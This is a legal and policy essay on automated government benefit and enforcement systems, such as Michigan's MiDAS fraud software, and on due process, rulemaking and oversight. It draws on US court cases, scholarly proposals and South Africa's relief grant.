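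MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with the quarterly wages their employers reported. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for four weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would divide the $5,200 by 13 and credit the claimant with $400 every week, which made a truthful report of no earnings in those nine weeks look dishonest.

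Next, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally given false information, and choose from eight answers to explain why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" received a fraud finding, even if they had denied lying. So did anyone who answered that another person had filed or certified the claim, and anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so a questionnaire could easily go to an old address or to an online account the claimant no longer checked.

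The claimant then received two notices with the same title and form number. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had paid too much. In the other, it accused the claimant of misleading it. Neither notice mentioned the other, and they often had different case numbers. The agency demanded its money back, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1 percent a month. It demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

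In November 2015 the US Department of Labor concluded that Michigan's practices violated federal law. Among other faults, the state agency had decided that people lied on purpose without any staff member assessing their credibility, and had sometimes relied on estimated wages. Its questionnaires and notices also did not clearly explain what it suspected.

### How often the fraud findings were wrong

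*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud and had an error rate of 93 percent. Both figures are often repeated, but the error rate comes from an early state review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

The completed review covered 49,910 people and reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports, however, that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud, and the reason for the overpayment determined whether the person owed a penalty.

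Appeals resolved another 4,955 fraud cases, only about 7 percent of the total. Appealing could help, since administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all the agency decisions they heard in the year to September 2016. The main failure was that so few people appealed, which is unsurprising given where the notices went.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from automation. The completed review attributed 64 percent of the unappealed findings to the computer alone, but the agency had previously estimated that only 14.8 percent of its fraud findings came from "auto-adjudication" as an earlier group of claimants used the term. The claimants in the Cahoo case first alleged that humans hardly ever reviewed the findings, then alleged only that the review was cursory. Staff could carry out almost every step, but they followed the same decision rules as the software.

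Human involvement was a weak safeguard against a bad rule. Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of the reversed cases, the original fraud finding had relied on averaged wages.

### The federal suit loses its class

In April 2015, claimants sued state officials in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review past cases. The change that helped most people therefore came through an agreement, without a court deciding whether MiDAS was constitutional.

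Cahoo and others sued contractors and agency staff for damages in 2017. *Qualified immunity* protects state officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claim. If the allegations were true, the state had taken people's benefits, wages and tax refunds without first giving them notice and a hearing, which Goldberg and similar cases clearly forbade. The officials argued that MiDAS had caused the harm, not them. As Ho and colleagues recount, the court rejected this because state employees had put the system in place and enforced its findings.

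The claimants then asked to represent everyone with a MiDAS fraud finding, which they estimated at about 67,000 people. In a class action, a few people can sue for many others if their claims share a question whose answer would settle something central to all of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found no such question because some people had received notices and others had not, staff had handled some cases, and the consequences differed. A staff member had opened Cahoo's case, and although she said she did not know about the accusation, someone had checked her online account 22 times before the agency found fraud.

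The judge thought a smaller class might have worked, made up of people whom the agency had found guilty solely because they did not return the questionnaire. But the named claimants in that group had not listed their legal claims when they went bankrupt, so disputes about them could have dominated the case. A month later another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, asked to take over as the class representative. The courts refused because she had waited four years.

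Without the class, the remaining claimants each had to prove their case on their own facts. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the MiDAS forms did not give people proper notice that they were accused of fraud, but it left a jury to decide how this had affected these claimants. It also denied immunity to two supervisors.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the immunity ruling by two votes to one. None of the four claimants then in the case had lost ongoing benefits. The state had accused them through MiDAS after their benefits ended, and had taken money only months or years later. They had a right to appeal in between, so *Goldberg* did not clearly apply. The majority said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work by hand.

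The majority wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program like MiDAS make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent. But it expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices violated due process, since the claimants would lose either way. This is a weakness of qualified immunity as a way to control new systems, because a court that skips the constitutional question when the law is unclear leaves the law unclear for the next agency.

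Judge Alice Batchelder dissented and would have let a jury hear the case. In her view, the injury happened when the agency found people guilty of fraud, so they should have had proper notice and a hearing before then.

### The state suit and what it decided

The state lawsuit did better, partly because it was against the agency itself, which, unlike individual officials, cannot claim qualified immunity. The agency demanded $19,910 from the lead claimant, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014. He used his individual remedy the next day by appealing the fraud finding, but he did not separately appeal the other notice, which said he had been ineligible. He also sent a letter from his former employer confirming he had not worked there while on benefits. The state took his tax refunds anyway. Three weeks after he sued in September 2015, the agency withdrew its findings, and it later returned the money.

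His lawyer told the court that this was "a structural challenge" to the process for finding fraud and seizing money, not another appeal of one finding. The agency replied that claimants could not sue for damages when they could have appealed. The trial court disagreed in 2016 because an appeal could not give enough relief to people challenging the whole scheme.

The parties then spent years disputing whether the claims were made in time. Claimants had six months to give notice of a claim, and an appeals court ruled in 2017 that this period began with the agency's fraud notices. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019, holding that the harm occurred only when the state took people's property. This made the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe timely, but not that of Karl Williams, whose employer had begun deducting money from his wages more than six months before he sued. The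 same reasoning later worked against the claimants in the federal case, because it meant that the notices and appeals had come before the harm.

Later in 2019, the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019) decided only that the claimants had described a valid claim. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) agreed by four votes to three. It held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Justice David Viviano, joined in dissent by Justice Brian Zahra, thought that only the legislature could create this right to damages, though he accepted that courts could order the government to stop violating the constitution. Justice Elizabeth Clement dissented separately.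 She would have kept the test that the Court of Appeals had been using, and under that test she would not have allowed damages in this case.

The Michigan Court of Appeals and the Michigan Supreme Court both assumed for argument's sake that the claimants' allegations were true, and the Supreme Court said that the claimants could recover damages if they proved them. Ho and colleagues write that the Court of Appeals found that the agency's untested automation violated the state constitution, but neither court made that finding.

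Michigan settled the Bauserman case for $20 million in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people had joined the case, while Ho and colleagues say that over 8,000 received compensation. Even the higher figure is a fraction of the people with fraud findings, although the state had already refunded many others through a separate review.

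### Missouri did it without MiDAS

People who qualify for benefits can lose them for reasons other than bad automation. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, the plaintiffs argued that the state ran the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people with low incomes buy food, in violation of federal law. Applicants had to complete an interview, but the office had too few staff to answer the phones. KCUR (2024) reported that the average wait on the interview line was over an hour in late 2023. The state automatically denied applications without an interview after 30 days, even if the applicant had tried to call. About half of all SNAP denials in Missouri were for missing an interview.

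The agencies in Missouri and Michigan both made it hard for people to respond and then counted the lack of a response against them, through a missed deadline in Missouri and an unanswered questionnaire in Michigan.

Ho and colleagues describe *Holmes* as a due process case and usefully contrast it with MiDAS, since Missouri got into similar trouble by failing to modernise. However, the ruling seems to have rested on statutes. According to *Federal court gives Missouri 60 days to remedy SNAP program violations*, by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), which represented the plaintiffs, the court ruled in May 2024 that the state had violated federal SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Specific statutory duties may have given the court a firmer basis for supervising the agency than the flexible Mathews balancing test would have.

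The court monitored monthly reports on the agency's performance. This was closer to a structural check than anything the MiDAS judges ordered, but progress was slow. In March 2025 the average wait on the interview line was still 49 minutes, and in May the court gave the state 60 days to fix the violations.

The case also raises doubts about simply preferring human decisions. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures showing that in 2023 officials across the country handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly or without adequate notice. An agency that refuses to automate may therefore be keeping a process that is already unfair.

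### When the vendor keeps its method secret

An outsider with access to MiDAS's rules could have understood them, but courts have had more trouble with vendors that treat their methods as trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge should not have considered his COMPAS score at sentencing, because neither of them could see how the vendor calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score and the judge had other reasons for the decision. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method and concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

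A federal court was more demanding in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used software from SAS Institute, which the Michigan claimants also sued, to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the details secret, and even the district could not check the scores. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the software had calculated their scores correctly. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

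The opportunity Loomis had to check his data would not have been enough in Houston, because a faulty calculation can produce a wrong score from correct data. The difference makes some sense if the score in *Loomis* was one consideration among several, while a score in Houston could lead to a teacher losing their job. However, it is hard to know how much weight a judge gives to a score, and a written warning does not help anyone find a mistake in the score.

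The Houston judge did not think the company had to disclose its trade secrets. A government can instead stop using the score for decisions that require due process. This puts pressure on the agency, which can buy a product that people can check.

Some courts order disclosure. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched his image to surveillance footage. In 2023 he won the right to details of the software and the databases behind the match, but he spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while fighting for this information.

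### Testing systems and making them readable

Ho and colleagues think agencies should have to evaluate their systems before lawsuits like these become necessary. *Evaluation* means measuring how often a decision system errs, and for whom, before and during its use. The Mathews test requires a court to weigh the risk of a wrongful decision, and they argue that nobody can do that properly if the agency has never measured the risk. They conclude that using AI without evaluation in decisions that meaningfully affect benefits is likely to violate due process.

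The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that due process in large benefit programmes depends more on managing quality than on individual appeals. The Michigan litigation supports this. Judges spent years on the wording of notices and the timing of seizures but gave much less attention to the design of the fraud rules. Checking a sample of fraud findings against actual weekly wages would probably have exposed the averaging problem within weeks.

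California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's software had marked as possibly fraudulent, and about 600,000 turned out to be legitimate. These stoppages resemble Goldberg more closely than the claims of the last four Cahoo plaintiffs did, because the agency was cutting off current payments. It could have investigated a random sample of the marked claims before stopping payment.

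The legal argument has a gap, though, because an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high, and *Mathews* does not require an agency to measure its error rate. A court could estimate the risk from the evidence the parties bring, as the Supreme Court did in Eldridge's case. Judges are also wary of inventing procedures for agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978, in *Vermont Yankee*, that courts generally cannot add to the steps federal law requires when agencies make rules. That case was not about due process, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it could be an obstacle to a general duty under administrative law to evaluate.

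Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that such a duty would be unfair to new technology. Agencies rarely test their human staff this thoroughly, so a strict rule for AI could keep a worse human process in place. They would let agencies run small pilots with safeguards before a full evaluation, and would scale the testing to the stakes. An agency with no figures on its human decisions could collect them while introducing the AI. They also want testing to continue after launch, because a tool that does well in a laboratory can do badly with real claimants.

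A Wisconsin tool for resolving held-up unemployment claims had estimated error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent. The federal measure of errors in such decisions ranges from 29 to 33 percent, but it also counts faults such as a poor explanation. Ho and colleagues conclude that the comparison remains unclear. They think agencies can learn to make such comparisons well, as the federal tax authority did with its telephone helpline.

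Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist there, prefer that agencies use interpretable or "glass box" AI, which shows which factors it used and how much weight it gave each. A benefits agency could then tell a claimant that a recent change of address had raised their fraud score, and the claimant could show that they had not moved. Garrett told Duke Law that a black box "offers no notice". He also says that interpretable models perform just as well as black boxes, which would mean that agencies lose little by choosing them. If interpretable models were much less accurate for some task, the Mathews balance would be more difficult, because they might wrongly refuse more people.

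*Position: AI's growing due process problem* goes further and argues that AI in its current form should not make any decision that requires due process, because it is hard to interpret and strongly protected by trade secret law. This is a good reason not to use a secret, untested model in benefit terminations, but Garrett's glass boxes seem to avoid both problems. A ban would also leave people like the SNAP applicants in Missouri with the process that had already failed them.

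Interpretability alone would not have fixed MiDAS. Its decision rules were simple, and anyone who read them could have seen that a claimant's failure to respond led to a fraud finding. The agency used them anyway and did not tell claimants how they worked. Garrett and Rudin are right to want testing as well, and Garrett says that testing in advance could have avoided much suffering and expense. But an agency can learn from a test that 10 percent of its terminations are wrong, and a particular claimant may still not know what to contest.

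Courts have so far adopted only parts of these proposals. They have required notice and hearings, refused to let officials blame a computer, and sometimes demanded disclosure or limited the use of a secret score. None of the cases here established a general constitutional duty to evaluate a system before using it, or to choose an interpretable one. Ho and colleagues therefore also look to legislation, agency rules and purchasing contracts. OMB already requires testing for high-impact AI, but its memorandum applies to federal agencies, and states run unemployment insurance and process SNAP applications.

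## Separation of powers, delegation and rules written in software

A hearing can show whether an agency treated one person correctly under its rules. Due process, including the Mathews test, has less to do with who may make the rules. The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which delegates some of it to agencies. Before an agency makes a binding rule, it must usually publish a proposal, let the public comment in writing and respond to significant objections. Agencies do not normally follow this process, called *notice and comment*, for software, so they can reprogram it to treat thousands of people differently without changing the published rules.

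### How code becomes a rule

Colorado used a computer system to decide who qualified for public benefits. The system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment, according to Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*. One of the rules concerned food stamps, and it took effect roughly like this:

1. State law entitled some people with past drug convictions to food stamps.
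2. Programmers turned the eligibility rules into code that rejected these people.
3. The system applied the code to applications across the state.
4. An applicant who appealed might win, but the system would still refuse the next person in the same position until someone changed the code.

No legislator voted for this rule, and the public had no chance to object. The programmers had in effect made law, probably by accident. Calo and Citron think such errors come more often from inattention than malice. The same system ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars.

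The food stamp rule contradicted the law, so Colorado could not have adopted it even with notice and comment. Publishing the rule would still have helped, because a welfare lawyer could have spotted the conflict before anyone lost benefits. In other cases, an agency may have the power to change a rule, and the only question is whether it should have announced the change first.

*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a risk tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to recommend what should happen to people it has arrested. ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations by changing its settings, without formal rulemaking. One study estimated that this cut releases by half.

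Another of Talbert's examples is less clear. The Social Security Administration requires the examiners who first decide disability claims to use a program called eCAT, which takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation that judges read on appeal. One update stopped examiners from using a particular medical-vocational rule to decide claims. By Talbert's own account, the agency wanted to prevent them from using it inadvertently, so the update may only have enforced the existing regulation. Talbert is more convincing on the broader concern that a judge reading the file cannot tell when the program left the examiner no room for a line of reasoning.

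American courts ask whether an agency's action is binding in practice, even if the agency does not call it a rule. Talbert would apply rulemaking requirements to software that meets three conditions: officials are required to use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; its design limits the lawful ways they can reason across many cases; and that design shapes the record that courts review.

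The last condition keeps the proposal manageable but leaves a gap. The official who decides on a Universal Credit advance never sees the score from DWP's fraud model, so the score may not shape the official's reasons. A similar American system could escape Talbert's test because its score is hidden from the official.

### Expertise as the reason for delegation

Some American lawyers think agencies should not have lawmaking power, because the Constitution gives it to Congress. But since 1935 the Supreme Court has allowed very broad delegations, as long as Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The usual justification is the practical one that modern problems are complicated and keep changing, and that agencies have expertise and flexibility Congress lacks.

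Calo and Citron argue that agencies undermine this justification when they automate. An agency that hands its decisions to a program it does not understand no longer supplies the expertise that led Congress to give it power. They ask why a Congress that liked automation would not hire the software company directly.

Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Other people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency and its partners also admitted that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them.

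The argument works well against Arkansas, but it does not apply to every agency that automates. An agency that builds a model, tests it and understands its weaknesses may gain expertise. Calo and Citron cite a survey of federal agencies in which 53 percent of AI uses were built in-house, and they acknowledge that most of their own examples come from the states. They want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise and responsiveness, such as models that help officials plan, and do not want to abolish agencies or ban the technology.

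Software can make an agency more flexible as well as more rigid. The Arkansas algorithm was rigid because it could not take account of an obvious fact about the person being assessed. But ICE's change to its risk tool shows that an agency can also use software to alter thousands of future decisions at once, which lets it act faster than anyone can check.

### Caputo on capable and accountable government

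Caputo sees this as the latest form of a problem that began in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. Judges and legislators could not work out whether a railway's prices were reasonable, so they left the question to experts, but then had trouble telling whether the experts had answered it well. Courts increasingly checked procedure instead, asking whether an agency had kept a record, heard objections and given reasons. Later generations added procedures and removed few, until the procedures themselves were hard to follow.

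Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap": a government needs sophisticated methods to deal with complex problems, but those methods make the government harder to oversee. *Scrutability*, or how easily outsiders can understand what the government does, connects the two. People need to be able to see why an agency made a decision and who was responsible for it. In Arkansas, everyone knew which agency had cut people's care, but even the agency could not explain why.

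Caputo thinks AI could ease the trade-off by explaining complicated records to judges, legislators and the public at low cost. It would help most with large numbers of fairly routine decisions, such as benefit claims. It should not settle disputes about values, such as how much safety is worth giving up for faster access to a drug, though it could show what is at stake. Caputo makes three proposals for keeping the AI itself under control.

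Caputo would require agencies to compile a dossier on each AI system they adopt for making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would document what the system does and how free officials are to disagree with it. It would also cover the data, error rates for different groups, attempts to make the system fail, monitoring plans, every later change, and the official in charge. If a vendor kept something secret, the agency would have to say what was missing and why. OMB already asks federal agencies for some of this information, but Caputo would make the dossier part of the legal record, so that someone challenging a decision could point to a missing or inadequate test.

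An agency that made a material change to a model would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. A change could be material if it altered the results, the reasons behind them, the groups affected or the basic design of the system.

Oversight needs to check more than a model's overall results, because these can stay the same when individual decisions change. Suppose a model refuses 30,000 of 100,000 disability claims. The agency retrains it to rely more on medical evidence and less on work history, and the new version also refuses 30,000. But it refuses 5,000 people the old version would have approved and approves 5,000 the old version would have refused. Future claimants also need to send different evidence. The agency could discover the changed decisions by running both versions on the same claims.

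Caputo is less clear about how much procedure should follow. Notice and an explanation would be lighter than full notice and comment, but he also says that the full process should apply when a new model changes the standard in practice, as the retrained disability model seems to do. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that courts cannot demand more procedure for changes to interpretive rules than Congress has required. Agencies would therefore have good reason to argue that their updates only interpret existing rules.

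Under **deference to audit**, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and arranged for someone independent to verify the work. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. This would suit judges, who can check whether an agency followed a procedure but cannot easily evaluate a neural network.

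An audit's value depends on who conducts it and what they test. An audit of MiDAS might have confirmed that the software correctly applied its rule about unanswered questionnaires, even though the rule was indefensible. Auditors would have to compare decisions with the law and with what had happened to claimants. Otherwise, deference to audits would protect the agency from the people best placed to find its mistakes.

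### Trump v. Slaughter and independent overseers

On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court made it harder to create an overseer who does not answer to the President. Since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, Congress had been able to protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal. The Court overruled that decision and held that the President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. It kept an exception for the Federal Reserve.

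The majority reasoned that if the President controls the agencies, voters know whom to blame when the agencies govern badly. Caputo treats *Slaughter* as part of a wider effort to move power to people the public can identify. In *Loper Bright* (2024), for instance, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

Voters can know who is responsible without knowing what went wrong. Federal agencies use AI in thousands of ways, and nobody can vote on each one. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a related point in a concurring opinion. He argued that the agencies still have their old powers, which now belong to the President, and that elections cannot be the only check on that power.

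Under the ruling, if Congress created the independent commission that Just Security proposed and gave it the power to shut down federal AI systems, the President would probably have to be able to remove its members. The President also controls most of the agencies using those systems. Caputo suggests that OMB could review the most important systems centrally. This would make it clear who was responsible, but the review would not be independent, because OMB is part of the President's own office.

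Some outside checks remain. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can investigate federal systems, but it cannot order an agency to switch one off. Inspectors general can disagree with their agencies, as one did over the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot, but the President can remove them. Federal judges have life tenure and can stop an unlawful system, so before deferring to an audit they should look closely at who can dismiss the auditor.

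*Slaughter* does not prevent a state from creating an independent overseer for its own agencies, and the systems in Michigan, Colorado and Arkansas all belonged to states.

### Could AI review every case?

Agencies make too many decisions for people to check all of them, so human auditors usually review a sample. Caputo suggests that one AI system could in theory review every decision another makes and pass the doubtful ones to people. He thinks this would be affordable because checking an answer is generally cheaper than producing it.

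A random sample gives a good estimate of how often a system errs. If the true error rate is 10 percent, a sample of 1,000 cases will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points. But most of the individual mistakes fall outside the sample, so sampling doesn't correct them. Reviewing every case could help find the people who were wrongly refused, including those who never appealed.

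Suppose 10,000 of an agency's 100,000 decisions are wrong. An AI auditor flags 80 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones. A different auditor, trained on the same data as the original system, shares many of its blind spots and flags only 20 percent of the wrong decisions.

| | Auditor with different blind spots | Auditor with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 8,000 | 2,000 |
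| Correct decisions flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 31% |

With the better auditor, staff could correct 8,000 mistakes by reviewing 12,500 files instead of 100,000. The worse auditor also checks every file but misses most of the mistakes. An agency that looked only at the flagged cases might conclude that the original system was working well.

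Full AI review is a useful addition to human sampling but a poor replacement for it, because people would still need to sample the cases the auditor did not flag. In a random sample of 500 of those cases, they would expect to find about 11 mistakes with the better auditor and about 43 with the worse one.

The claim about cost is also weaker for benefits decisions than for some other work. A computer can check a mathematical proof using only the proof, but checking whether someone is too disabled to work may require a new medical examination. An AI auditor of MiDAS would have needed claimants' actual weekly wages, which were often missing, and an auditor of eCAT could not see arguments that the program had kept out of the file. Caputo acknowledges that AI oversight may introduce its own errors and biases, but offers no trial in a real agency to show how common they would be.

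### Courts, communities and public authorship

Caputo mostly wants to help existing institutions understand AI. Other legal scholars are more concerned that people have had no say in the systems that affect them.

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) starts from a footnote in *Carolene Products*, a 1938 Supreme Court case. The Court said that judges should usually trust legislatures on economic matters, but might need to look more closely at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities", whom prejudice can shut out of ordinary politics. The legal scholar John Hart Ely later developed this into a theory that courts should intervene when those in power block political change to keep themselves in office, or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of hostility or a refusal to see shared interests.

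Katyal sees a similar failure in AI. Minorities may be missing from the data that developers use, or overrepresented in records of past suspicion. A Pennsylvania tool for screening families for child welfare services used data in which Black families were likely overrepresented, because people referred them more often. Private companies also build many of these systems and keep them secret. In West Virginia, a vendor's algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000, and a court found the vendor had given no ascertainable standards for the decision.

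Katyal would separate the system that decides from the body that reviews it, and would create independent, court-like bodies where lawsuits are too difficult. One of her models is the European requirement to assess the risks of some data processing in advance. This requirement is a weak example of independence because the organisation that decides to process the data is also responsible for the assessment.

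The comparison between data and politics is limited, because adding more members of a minority to a dataset may make a model more accurate for them but does not give them a vote on how the agency uses it. American courts also do not treat poor people as a minority entitled to this kind of protection, so many benefit claimants would not qualify. Critics of Ely object that his theory gives too much weight to fair process and too little to substantive rights. Yet the argument is stronger for software than for laws in one respect, because courts defer to legislatures on the ground that voters elected them, and the programmers in Colorado were not elected.

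*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) takes three ideas from Protestant political thinkers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, such as Johannes Althusius. *Covenant* means that power must come from the consent of the people under it. *Consociation* means that a society consists of many communities, which share power but keep control over their own affairs. *Resistance* means that people may lawfully refuse to obey authorities who break the terms on which they hold power.

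Applied to AI, this would require a government to get authorisation through representative institutions before using a system. Tribal governments, tenant councils and unions could accept or reject systems within their own domains. Individuals could refuse to submit to a system that imposed moral beliefs on them, even before it had harmed them. Mei and Broyde worry, for example, about schools that use chatbots to guide pupils' emotions and behaviour.

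Existing law supports parts of this argument. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, and could not threaten to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid funding to make it expand Medicaid. A federal agency that used the same threat to make states adopt a fraud model would face a serious constitutional challenge. Workers can already bargain collectively over many of their working conditions, which might include monitoring software.

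The case for local vetoes is weaker. Mei and Broyde cite *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) for the principle that government power comes from the people. But the Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank, partly because one state should not be able to obstruct an institution created for the whole country. By similar reasoning, a tenant council might have no right to block a housing system that an elected legislature had approved. Mei and Broyde also acknowledge that American law does not recognise a right to resist in the older sense, although people can sometimes sue over a credible threat of punishment. And a right of conscience fits a chatbot that teaches values better than it fits a fraud score, because claimants do not have to believe anything to be scored.

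Their most useful proposal may be to consult organised groups before a system goes live. A claimants' union could notice problems that individuals would miss, and it would still be there to consult when the agency changed the model.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes that the public write the principles AI models are trained to follow. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written "constitution", and Abiri objects that a company has no democratic mandate to write one. The new version Anthropic published in January 2026 is still the company's own document. Under Abiri's proposal, a country would first teach the public about AI and gather its ideas. A smaller group of experts and representatives would then draft the text in private, and the public or an elected body would vote on it. Developers of powerful models would have to use the approved text in training.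 Special AI courts would settle disputes about what the principles mean, and their rulings would help train later models.

Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and leaves several problems open. Companies operate in many countries, which might want different principles, and forcing developers to train on an official text might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Abiri is mainly interested in whether citizens believe that power is rightful. But Lazar thinks legitimacy depends on how people use their power, so a popular document could not make an improper system legitimate.

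The proposal does not cover many of the systems that have caused trouble in public decisions. It covers large, advanced models, whereas MiDAS followed simple rules and DWP's fraud model performs one narrow task. Colorado's programmers could not have learned from broad fairness principles how state law treated drug convictions. Public authorship would be more relevant if agencies began using general-purpose models to interpret rules and make judgements across many programmes.

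### Would more procedure make bad agencies worse?

Many people already wait too long for public services, and each new oversight requirement takes time from staff who could be dealing with claims. Caputo gives this objection considerable weight. The federal workforce is smaller relative to the population than it was in the 1960s, although the government has more to do. Officials spend much of their effort preparing for lawsuits. Critics of regulation similarly complain that rules for companies can become too rigid to change.

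Procedural requirements can also favour those with more resources. A construction company is better able than children with asthma to hire lawyers to comment on a clean-air rule. If agencies opened every software update to comment, vendors might comment much more than benefit claimants. Caputo suggests that AI could explain proposals in plain language and help people write useful comments. An agency could slant the explanations in its own favour, so he would have an outside body check samples of them.

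The danger is greatest when procedure delays a correction. If a faulty model wrongly refuses 500 people a month and the fix needs a year of notice and comment, another 6,000 people would be wrongly refused in the meantime. Both Caputo's trigger and Talbert's test could apply to such a fix, because it would noticeably change the results. They need an exception for changes that make a system lawful again. The agency could then make the correction immediately, publish it and let others check it afterwards.

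Other updates need little or no extra procedure. Talbert would exempt small changes to screens, workflows and thresholds that neither affect the available reasoning nor materially affect results. Caputo would require less documentation when less is at stake. He would also let courts send a faulty system back for repair without cancelling every decision it had made, so that people correctly receiving benefits would keep them.

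Caputo argues that the approach is worthwhile only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems agencies use. If it grows just as fast, he says, the dossier will only add paperwork and the proposal will have failed. He has reason to expect success, since an agency can reuse an audit across many cases, but he has no measurements yet. A state could start with the systems that can take away someone's income or liberty, and record the staff hours the audits take and the wrongful decisions they prevent.

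## Fair procedure in South African, British and European law

American courts have rarely ruled on a whole decision system. A South African court did so in January 2025, when it struck down the automated checks used for a grant that millions of people receive. Britain and the European Union rely more on data protection law, which mostly gives rights to individuals, though other parts of their law can also apply to a whole system.

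### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. Applicants could at first use other channels besides the electronic one, but new regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only. Under those regulations and later amendments, a claim goes through these steps:

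1. The applicant fills in an online form, declares that they have too little money and answers questions about how they get by.
2. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. A match may suggest that they have other support.
3. SASSA checks how much money entered the applicant's bank account that month. If it was more than R624, SASSA refuses the grant.
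4. If the databases and the bank disagree, SASSA follows the bank.
5. An applicant who is refused can appeal online within 90 days, but cannot submit new evidence.

SASSA repeats the checks every month. They are simple comparisons, closer to MiDAS than to DWP's machine-learning model. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues that the same risks could arise wherever governments use AI to make decisions.

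The bank check counts every deposit as income. Suppose a woman earns R300 a month washing clothes, and a neighbour puts R400 into her account so that she can buy his groceries. Her deposits come to R700, so SASSA refuses her, although she earned less than half the limit. On appeal, she could use a letter from the neighbour only if she had already sent it with her application, and the online form has no place for one.

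Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, records that after the new regulations took effect, applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Gaffley compares the 5.6 million with the 16 million people who benefited at the start, which makes the fall look larger. Automation does not explain the whole fall, because the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350.

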